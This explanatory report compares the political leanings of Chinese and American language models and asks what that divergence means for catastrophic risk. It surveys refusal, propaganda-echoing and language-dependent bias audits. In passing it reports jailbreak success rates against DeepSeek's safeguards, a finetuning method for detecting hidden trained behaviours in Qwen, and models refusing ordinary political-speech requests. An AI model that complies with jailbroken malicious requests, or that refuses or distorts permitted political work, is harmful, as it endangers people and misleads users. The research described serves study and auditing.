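# Whether AI systems aligned to rival states raise or lower global catastrophic risk

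## What exactly is the question?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, differ in how they describe politics, and some of the differences are between models from rival states. Taiwan is the standard example. The island has had its own government since 1949, and the People's Republic of China claims it as a province. The AI company Opper asked seven models about this in its online poll *is taiwan a region of china*. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered that Taiwan is a province of China and has belonged to it "since ancient times". GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, described a self-governing polity that Beijing claims but does not govern, and whose status is disputed. But Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, gave much the same answer as the American models.

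It is hard to say whether differences of this kind make a global catastrophe more or less likely, partly because "aligned", "catastrophe" and "different" each have several meanings, and the answer depends on which ones are used.

### Two meanings of alignment

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which fragment of text probably comes next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run a huge body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are good. The model can then continue a political party's newspaper as readily as a physics textbook. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers so that it replies as an assistant, in a certain tone and within certain limits.

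A company that runs a model as an online service can also put a filter in front of it. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked Qwen3 Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "Is Taiwan a country?" and the server returned an error code instead of an answer. Such a filter is absent when someone runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. But whatever the model learned in training stays in its parameters until someone trains it out.

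Political alignment is training or filtering that makes a model's answers fit a state's or political camp's account of events, loyalties or values. Safety alignment is training meant to make a model do what its developers intend and avoid catastrophic harm, whatever the model's politics. The two use largely the same techniques, and in China the same rules cover both. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak Asia-research institute CEIAS, reports that Chinese technical standards list violations of "core socialist values" as a category of safety risk, alongside discrimination and commercial violations. Before a public launch, a provider must show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90% of the questions in a 2,000-question test covering all these categories. A Chinese regulator can therefore call a model safe partly because it follows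 the official line on Taiwan.

Political obedience and strong safeguards do not always go together. NIST, the US government's standards institute, measured them separately when it tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. The models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American reference models did. The most secure of them also responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets a request past the safety training), compared with 8% for the American models. Because NIST belongs to one of the rival governments, its count of "narratives" calls for some caution, though the jailbreak results call for less because outsiders can try the jailbreaks themselves. NIST's 2026 assessment of a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was more favourable, describing the safeguards as mixed and finding some signs of better resistance to jailbreaks.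 Still, the DeepSeek result shows why the phrase "loyal to a state" needs care, since a model can favour a government in every answer and still carry out harmful requests from anyone who jailbreaks it.

The definition of political alignment is not specific to China. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) gave Chinese and American chatbots the same prompts and found that the American chatbots' answers were more factual overall, but were occasionally negative towards China and contained assumptions of their own.

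### What counts as a catastrophe

The usual reference for the term "global catastrophic risk" is *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on dangers that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre behind the project, said that an event that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify, but one that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage does, even if some region escapes unharmed. The editors declined to set an exact threshold between the two. Later writers tend to use the higher figures as the threshold, as Baum's 2009 review of the book does.

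In this report, global catastrophic risk means the chance of an event that does serious damage to human wellbeing worldwide, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a much narrower definition, reserving "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today.

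An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers its potential. Extinction qualifies, and Grey and Segerie also include a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it, could qualify even if it killed no one. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions might not, because the survivors could rebuild. If rival models made war slightly more likely and permanent lock-in slightly less likely, someone who counts deaths in this century could conclude that they raise risk, while someone who counts lost futures could conclude from the same evidence that they lower it.

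### Facts, loyalties and values

Divergence, as a technical term, means a systematic difference between models from rival states in the facts they assert, the side they favour or the values they apply. A systematic difference can have exceptions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that a Chinese model answers "Yes" when a user asks whether China violates human rights, and that an OpenAI image model inserts Beijing's official terminology for Taiwan. Lim and Röttger (2026) found that the language of the question also shifts the answers of both American and Chinese models.

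The Taiwan question combines all three kinds of difference, which is one reason people argue about it so unproductively. Whether Beijing has administered the island since 1949 is a matter of fact, and it has not. Whose claim to the island deserves deference is a matter of loyalty, and whether the wishes of its 23 million residents should settle the issue is a matter of values. Other examples separate the three.

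One example of a factual error concerns Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions* (2026), a press account of a study by the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, reports that one Chinese model called him a Japanese scientist. That answer does not even praise China. It is false whatever a person's loyalties or moral outlook, and anyone with an encyclopedia can check it.

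A model can show loyalty to a state without saying anything false. CEIAS describes an investigation by the China Media Project, a research group, into the internal instructions that Alibaba's Qwen3 produces for itself. For questions about China, these included keeping the answer "positive and constructive". For questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instruction was to be neutral and objective. A model could follow both instructions by choosing which facts to mention. Loyalty also appears in answers to questions that are hardly controversial. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, a Qwen model stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China before discussing the food.

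*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey has 36 statements about matters such as care, fairness, authority and loyalty. The study used 19 questions from the other, about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty are justifiable. Surprisingly, the models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, only slightly reduced the tilt towards American answers.

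One of those models was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which Ko also tested with ten questions about Taiwan. It passed only two in English and three in Chinese. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and to pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's self-government and avoid Beijing's set phrases, so the score measures distance from Taipei's position as much as accuracy. Either way, the same model leaned towards Beijing on sovereignty and towards Americans on private morals.

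Haslett and colleagues left out survey questions about political regimes, for which Chinese responses were missing, and the two governments probably disagree most on that subject. Their result therefore doesn't show that Chinese and American models share values across the board. But it does weaken the assumption that a model that takes a state's side must also have absorbed the moral outlook of its people.

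### Compared with what?

"More risk" means more than in some alternative, which writers on this subject often leave unstated. At least three alternatives are worth distinguishing.

One alternative to rival models is a value monoculture, in which nearly all powerful AI systems apply the same values, whether American, Chinese or a negotiated blend. Compared with that, rival models look like a form of insurance, because if the dominant values turn out to contain a serious mistake, someone still has a system that does not share it.

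Another alternative keeps the variety but detaches it from governments, so that many sets of values coexist within each country. Some of this exists already. Gardels argues in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples, and quotes the head of the French AI company Mistral on how French values differ from American ones. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that American firms such as Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, a Chinese model, so models from rival states are already used within one economy. Models aligned to states look considerably worse than this mixture, because two or three blocs would offer less variety than many developers and each bloc has an army.

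Another comparison is with a world where the models share facts but differ in values. Chinese and American models would agree about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but weigh public order against individual liberty differently. This isolates the effect of disagreement about facts. Most of the hoped-for benefits of divergence come from different values or from independently built systems, and neither requires a model to be wrong about who Liu Xiaobo was. An agreed record can be wrong everywhere at once, but that is an argument for independent checking, and a model that repeats its government's version does little of it.

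### The routes from divergence to risk

Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) gives a compact version of the pessimistic case: models that learn from separate national bodies of data could reinforce mistrust and make conflicts harder to resolve. That is one route among several. Those that lead to more risk are:

- Split facts: rivals lose a common epistemic environment, the sources and methods through which people and governments find out what is true.
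- Hostility: models that favour their own side deepen mistrust between populations and make war more likely.
- Bad crisis advice: leaders misjudge an opponent because their model reflects the official view of that opponent.
- Blocked cooperation: states fail to agree on limits or joint action against dangers that threaten them all.

Those that lead to less risk are:

- No lock-in: no single set of values gains control of the long-run future.
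- No single point of failure: different systems are less prone to correlated failure, in which several go wrong together because they share a cause.
- Room for moral trade: parties with different values each give up what matters less to them, and both do better by their own values.

Several of these can affect the same event. In a pandemic, disagreement over the facts could delay a joint response, while a second, independently built system might catch a warning the first missed. Divergence can change both the probability of a disaster and its size. Having two separate systems may make failures more frequent but make it less likely that everything fails at once.

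### Now and later

The routes also operate in different periods. In the near term, people and governments consult models and then decide for themselves, so divergence between models affects events through human readers, who can ignore an answer, ask a second model or read a newspaper. Differences in facts and loyalties matter most in this period, because they shape how readers see the world and whom they blame for its problems.

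In a later period, AI systems might hold power themselves. They might run budgets, laboratories and weapons, or negotiate for their states, with people unable or unwilling to check each decision. The values the systems act on would then matter directly. The bargaining range (the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting) would also matter, as would the systems' ability to find a settlement within it and trust each other to keep it. Safety alignment would also become far more important, because a powerful system that repeats its government's positions while pursuing some other goal endangers both that government and its rivals.

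Chatbot answers are weak evidence about this later period. Ozerov also asked Chinese models political questions while running them as coding agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. In that setting, the models typically refused less often and were less likely to endorse Beijing's positions. Changing the software around the same model was enough to weaken its apparent loyalty, and nobody yet knows how much of that loyalty would carry over into decisions about money or weapons.

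## How much do models from rival states differ?

Chinese and American models differ most on subjects that the Chinese government polices, and even there the two groups overlap. In the broadest recent comparison, Ozerov at the testing company Vals AI put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to 25 models in October 2026. Ten models were Chinese and eleven American, and the questions were in English, Russian, Spanish, and simplified and traditional Chinese. Ozerov scored each model's "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with an official position, described the Chinese government in terms a Western liberal democrat would consider favourable, or sided with state authority on a question of principle.

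Ozerov's chart appears to list the models in order of lean. Chinese models take the first six places, starting with DeepSeek R1, and none of the last eleven, which end with the American Grok 4.7. The groups mix in between, where South Korea's Solar Pro 4 is above four Chinese models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is above the Chinese MiMo V2.6 Pro. A model's nationality is therefore a fair guide to its place on the list, but it predicts any single answer poorly.

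A single score of this kind mixes facts, loyalties and values. Other studies make it possible to separate them, and the gap is quite different for each.

### Refusals and false statements

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. Of the Chinese models, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

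Because a refusal leaves the user uninformed but doesn't mislead them, Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the essential facts altogether. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at around 8%, though BaiChuan had refused most of the questions. Some of these answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the main point, such as an answer about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

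On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups was much smaller. CEIAS likewise got clear answers when it asked Chinese models about other countries' geography, education and food. The models do disagree over facts, but on a limited set of subjects, and these audits give no reason to think that Chinese and American models disagree about chemistry, for example.

Most of the models in Pan and Xu's study date from 2023, and refusal now seems to matter less. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position instead. Endorsement is arguably worse than refusal for someone trying to learn what happened, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

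NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media affiliated with the Chinese state, on subjects such as Taiwan's democracy and the South China Sea. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time. The sample is small and all ten claims favoured Beijing, so the figure measures how often the models fail to correct one government's falsehoods, not how often they are wrong in general.

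The same model can also give different accounts of the facts in different languages. StopFake describes an audit by the group Policy Genome, which asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several in Russian endorsed the Kremlin's claims.

CAISI, the US government centre within NIST that tests AI models, calculates the percentage of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers match. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, matched about 26% in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It matched 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic.

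Comparable official scores for newer models are hard to find. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered five domains, including hacking and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities and safeguards, and the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Evidence on the politics of current models has to come from academics, companies and think tanks.

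### Whose side the models take

CEIAS looked for loyalty to Beijing in Chinese models' answers about other countries. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, first in English and then in Mandarin. The questions ranged from cuisine to surveillance. Anthropic's model Claude graded every answer from 0 to 3. A 2 meant that material about China displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely dealt with the country and read like official Chinese rhetoric. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and then moved on to the leadership of China's Communist Party.

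On the ten most sensitive topics, 24% of the English answers and 59% of the Mandarin answers scored 2 or 3, but the models differed widely. Kimi's share rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin, DeepSeek V3.2's from 35% to 75%, and GLM-5's from 8% to 62%, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14% in both languages. Scores depended on the topic, not on whether the country was a friend or a rival of China. Across all 40 topics in English, excluding Taiwan, about one answer in ten scored 2 or 3.

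The answers about Taiwan differed from the rest. CEIAS judged 81% of the 160 answers to be significantly censored, and Qwen, which was steady elsewhere, failed on 97.5% of its answers.

CEIAS tested no American model, so its figures don't measure how much Chinese and American models differ. GPT-6 seems very unlikely to insert party slogans into an answer about Estonia, but an American model might have comparable habits, such as judging every country by American ideas of press freedom. A scale designed to detect Beijing's phrases would miss those habits.

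*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used a more symmetrical design. Lim and Röttger drew 60 political issues from about 13,400 news articles, half concerning China and half the United States, and inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. With three phrasings and two languages, this came to 36,000 prompts for each of four models. The table combines the texts they classed as mostly or entirely negative.

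| Model | China issues, asked in English | China issues, asked in Chinese | US issues, asked in English | US issues, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 33.4% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 39.7% | 32.6% | 17.8% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 34.1% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 27.1% | 10.8% | 19.0% | 30.4% |

The China issues came from American news and the US issues from Chinese news, so it is fair to compare models only within each column. In English, DeepSeek wrote negatively about China as often as GPT-4o-mini did. The models differ most clearly in the last column, where both Chinese models wrote negatively about the United States almost twice as often as Llama and nearly four times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Someone who reads only Chinese would therefore see much more than the modest disagreement visible in English.

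Lim and Röttger also compared the full distributions of answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.066, slightly more than the 0.056 from changing the model's country of origin. Language mattered more on many issues about China, and origin mattered more on most issues about the United States. Pan and Xu found that origin affected refusals far more than language did. The two results are compatible because a model can answer every question and still change its tone with the language.

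American models also score the same policy higher when the United States backs it than when China does. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two mundane international policies from 0 to 100, changing only the name of the supporting power. The policies were a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. GPT-5's average score was 80.5 with American backing and 66.6 with Chinese backing. Claude Sonnet's average fell from 72.0 to 54.5 and Gemini's from 85.0 to 49.9, while DeepSeek's barely changed, from 85.2 to 84.8.

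Chupilkin then asked for a short justification along with the score. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, had been the most even-handed of the four when it gave only a number, but it now gave 74.8 with American backing and 61.5 with Chinese backing, citing concerns about data sharing and trust. The experiment was small, with ten runs for each combination of policy and supporter. Chupilkin also points out that some of the distrust may be legitimate, because who backs a policy can affect whether it will work. However, the models lowered their scores without being asked to consider the backer.

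Tests on historical disputes give even less support to the idea that models fall into two blocs, each favoring its own side. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) wrote a neutral description of each of 109 historical events, along with two opposing national accounts. Models had to choose one account, call both equally correct or reject both. In disputes between the United States and China, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account 71% of the time and the Chinese one 14%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B chose the American account 31% of the time and the Chinese one 21%, and most often called them equally correct. GigaChat-Max also chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time.

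The American–Chinese comparison rests on only 14 events, each run three times, so the gap for Qwen amounts to four answers. The result for GigaChat is harder to dismiss. But all of these preferences were easy to override with a prompt. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four, including GPT-4o-mini, chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* distinguishes absolute bias, which compares one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, which compares different models' ratings of the same leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, showed a pro-Western bias in absolute terms. It consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, above Xi Jinping, and it rated Taiwan and Japan highest among places. But it was pro-Beijing in relative terms, because it rated Xi and Vladimir Putin significantly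 higher than the American and French models did. How much rival states' models differ depends on relative bias, which can exist even when every model leans the same way.

DeepSeek's newer models may have moved further from the rest. *Cross-Model Audit*, from the team behind a 2026 *Nature* paper on state media and AI, compares nine current models by asking judges which of two answers is more favourable to a country. It then uses the Bradley–Terry method to rank the models from these pairwise judgements. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for favourability to China in both languages, with odds of about 40 to 1 against the average model, which means its answer would be judged more favourable roughly 98% of the time. In English, it described China's political system with the party's phrase "whole-process people's democracy".

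The same team's research also shows that American models give answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The *Nature* paper, *State media control influences large language models*, compared each model's answers to the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. A more favourable answer could still be critical, because it was compared only with the same model's English answer. In the team's later *Model Audit*, all nine current models showed the same tendency. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the Chinese answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English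 answers already followed the party line.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech, asked ten mostly American models for protest flyers and poems criticising governments (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi and produced all five against Donald Trump, whereas Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none for any country. When the board asked for opinions, however, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. An American model can therefore disapprove of the Chinese government and still refuse more requests to criticise it than to criticise the US government, which is hard to describe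 as loyalty to either side.

### Values, and whether they are converging

The evidence for a split is even weaker on moral questions. Haslett and colleagues found an American tilt in both countries' models. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) tested models on dilemmas in which two good things conflict. Chinese and Western models ranked the goods in much the same order, with truth above loyalty, the long term above the short term and the community above the individual.

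The preference for the community does not fit well with the idea that these models have simply absorbed American values, since people often describe American culture as individualist. A choice between abstract words in a dilemma is perhaps not a very good test of either culture. But the models resemble one another in both studies, though it is less clear whose values they share.

The dilemma study is at best suggestive evidence that values converge as models become more capable. The larger models from both sides, including Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, tended to stick to a rule even after the researchers spelled out the consequences. The researchers attribute this to the models' size rather than their origin. But the models are now old, and comparing large and small models from the same period doesn't show how values change over the years. Models that all tend to follow rules may also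 follow different ones. And DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far more capable than those three, is an outlier on China, so growing capability has not removed political differences.

Models can also become alike when developers train one on another's outputs, a technique called distillation. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood reported that all the major American AI companies, including Google, Anthropic and xAI, had accused Chinese firms of doing this without permission. If the accusations are right, some Chinese models have learned partly from American models' answers, which could help explain why they resemble American models. None of the audits here measures how much of the resemblance comes from distillation.

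Transfer in the other direction seems to depend on the method. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's answer denied that there was any evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while the new model's answer stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

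Models built by directly retraining a Chinese model have a more mixed record. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, found that some Japanese companies' retrained versions kept Chinese political content. Colville, Yang and colleagues, in *Guided Intelligence*, tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese originals, and found none completely free of official "guidance", the party's term for steering public opinion. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, but that the original's lean could still appear. Retrained models may differ from distilled ones because they start from the original's parameters, whereas distilled models learn from outputs that their developers select. Where a company is based is an imperfect guide to where its model's politics came from.

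The evidence shows that the models differ little in private morality, and their differences in political values are largely unmeasured. Some of Ozerov's questions were about principles, but the published score combines them with questions of fact. An audit could fill the most important gap by asking Chinese and American models when a government may override a court, or what it owes to people who oppose it, and comparing the answers with surveys in both countries.

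### How the method changes the result

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how the researchers asked and scored their questions. For example, they defined neutral differently. Pan and Xu checked answers against facts, so a correct answer about Gao Yu had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. Someone in Beijing could apply that test and get the same result. Lim and Röttger's scale treats a balanced text as neutral, even on an issue such as the treatment of Uyghurs, where many human rights researchers would call balance a distortion. Ozerov's definition openly adopts a Western liberal-democratic viewpoint, and CAISI applies the US government's.

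The choice of topics matters at least as much. Most of these audits consist mainly of questions about China, so they can detect bias towards Beijing but would miss much of any bias towards Washington. The studies that treated the two countries alike, by Lim and Röttger, Chupilkin, and Salnikov and colleagues, all found American models that favoured the American side. The audits focused on China have therefore probably exaggerated how much of the divergence comes from Chinese models departing from a neutral norm.

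Forced choices also cause problems. When Ozerov required a yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned more often about what the tester expected. After Salnikov and colleagues attached each historical account to the wrong country, Qwen rejected both accounts in 67% of answers about the United States and China, up from 10%, although the accounts themselves were the same. A forced choice therefore partly measures how a model reacts to a country's name. Free answers avoid this and are closer to how people use chatbots, but someone has to interpret them.

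Researchers also have to decide how to treat refusals. In the *Nature* paper's method, refusals went to the judges like any other answer and usually lost. The later *Model Audit* drops questions that a model refused in either language, which affected 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ozerov's charts let the reader count a non-answer as neutral, count it as pro-China or leave it out. People will choose differently depending on whether they regard silence about Tiananmen as obedience or caution, and their choice will change the results for models that refuse often.

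A model's answers also depend on how researchers access it. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, which gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. CEIAS found a large gap between languages, but it used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosting companies. It warned that other means of access might produce different answers. A developer's own app may have filters that work in every language.

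Ozerov found that a single sentence telling a model it was working for a company in the United States generally reduced its lean towards China, much as running it as a coding agent did. This suggests that the audits partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to its apparent audience, so two states using the same model could get different political views from it.

Finally, nearly all the large audits use an AI model as the grader, because no team of people could read so many answers. This would be a serious flaw if the graders shared the biases under test. Chupilkin's results give some reason for concern, since GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all rated a policy lower when China was named. But classifying a text's tone is a different task from approving a policy, and people can check it. Lim and Röttger chose Gemini 2.5 Flash after trained annotators labeled 500 texts by hand. Its agreement with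 the annotators scored 0.81 out of 1 and was almost the same in English and Chinese. CEIAS relied on Claude alone, without a full panel of human graders. The *Cross-Model Audit* used one American judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and one Chinese judge, DeepSeek V3.2. It fitted a separate ranking for each judge as well as a combined one, so readers can check whether the judge's nationality changes the result.

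## What makes a model take a state's side?

A model can acquire a political lean from its pretraining text, the post-training that turns it into an assistant, the laws its developer has to follow, or the web pages it looks up while answering. The cause matters because it determines who could remove the lean. For example, a company can retrain its own model, but it can't make the Chinese-language internet less one-sided.

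### Training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace Chinese state media from newspapers to chatbot answers. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with those articles.

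About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the copied text.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material. The researchers gave models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

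Only the third of the six studies changed a model's training text and measured the result. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an American open-weight model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media and ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, but weaker. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described it as a democracy, while the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still called it an autocracy.

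This shows that scripted text can bias a model, but not that it biased GPT or Claude. Llama 2 was trained on the articles in a concentrated batch, whereas commercial models are trained on them mixed into a vast amount of other text. The fourth and fifth studies therefore compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English for signs of the effect. Nine research assistants were shown pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, unlabelled and in the same language. They judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions about other subjects. An AI judge found the same gap in several models' answers to real users' questions.

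The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media, the more favourably four models described its government in the local language compared with English. This is only a correlation, and countries such as Turkmenistan and Norway differ in many ways besides press freedom. The four models are also old, but all nine newer models in the team's *Model Audit* still favour China more in Chinese.

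Another experiment keeps the language as Chinese and changes only the script. People in mainland China write with simplified characters and people in Taiwan with traditional ones. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) asked Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability of a "yes" was 0.91 in simplified characters, 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, simplified passages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional ones did. The script seems to cue the model to continue one country's writing rather than the other's. However, Nvidia also used post-training data generated by Chinese companies' models, so web text may not be the only cause.

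### Post-training

If a model's lean came only from its pre-training text, it would be the same before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this on seven open-weight models, three Western and four Chinese, by comparing each model's base version, which has had only pre-training, with its finished chat version.

Bladon and Bent wrote short descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and swapped the countries' names. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country in each answer, and the main analysis used only the 31 of 79 incidents in which the model usually did.

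The study measured preference for China in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a model chose China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1.

The other models moved less. Post-training shifted all three Western models away from China and shifted Qwen, GLM 4 and Baichuan 2 towards it. Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly away from China. So six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developers' nationality, but seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM 4, whose listed base version may already have had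 some post-training.

Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Baichuan finished at +0.17, GLM at −0.10 and Yi at −0.72. The Western models didn't simply support their own countries either. Mistral, a French model, scored −1.46 on favourability to France when asked in English and +0.45 when asked in French. The English score is unreliable because Mistral put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers.

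Qwen's preference held up in some further tests. It still scored +1.37 when told to be as neutral as possible. When the countries were fictional, it rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so it wasn't just repeating facts about real countries. But when it wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, its score fell to +0.84. Reasoning first is closer to how people use chatbots, so the headline figure probably overstates what a user would notice.

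All seven models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the incidents leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) partly fills that gap by training the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the chat version's internal activity on harmless prompts. The imitation carried over to other subjects but broke down on politically sensitive ones about China. It did not break down when the same procedure was used on a pair of Llama 2 models. Something in Qwen's post-training therefore dealt specifically with those subjects, though the experiment can't show what Alibaba intended.

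The results on training text and post-training conflict less than Bladon and Bent's title suggests. Waight and colleagues mostly compared answers about China's government across languages, while Bladon and Bent's main result comes from asking models in English to choose between two countries. All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models also favoured China slightly more in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds, and post-training didn't reliably widen that gap. These findings fit the idea that training text ties political associations to a language and post-training adds a preference for a country. The gap between languages could also come from the translations, which Claude wrote in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

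The Llama experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the model on the scripted articles and then gave it ordinary English post-training, and the lean remained. Post-training can apparently create a lean that didn't come from the earlier training text, and it can also leave an existing one in place.

### What the law requires

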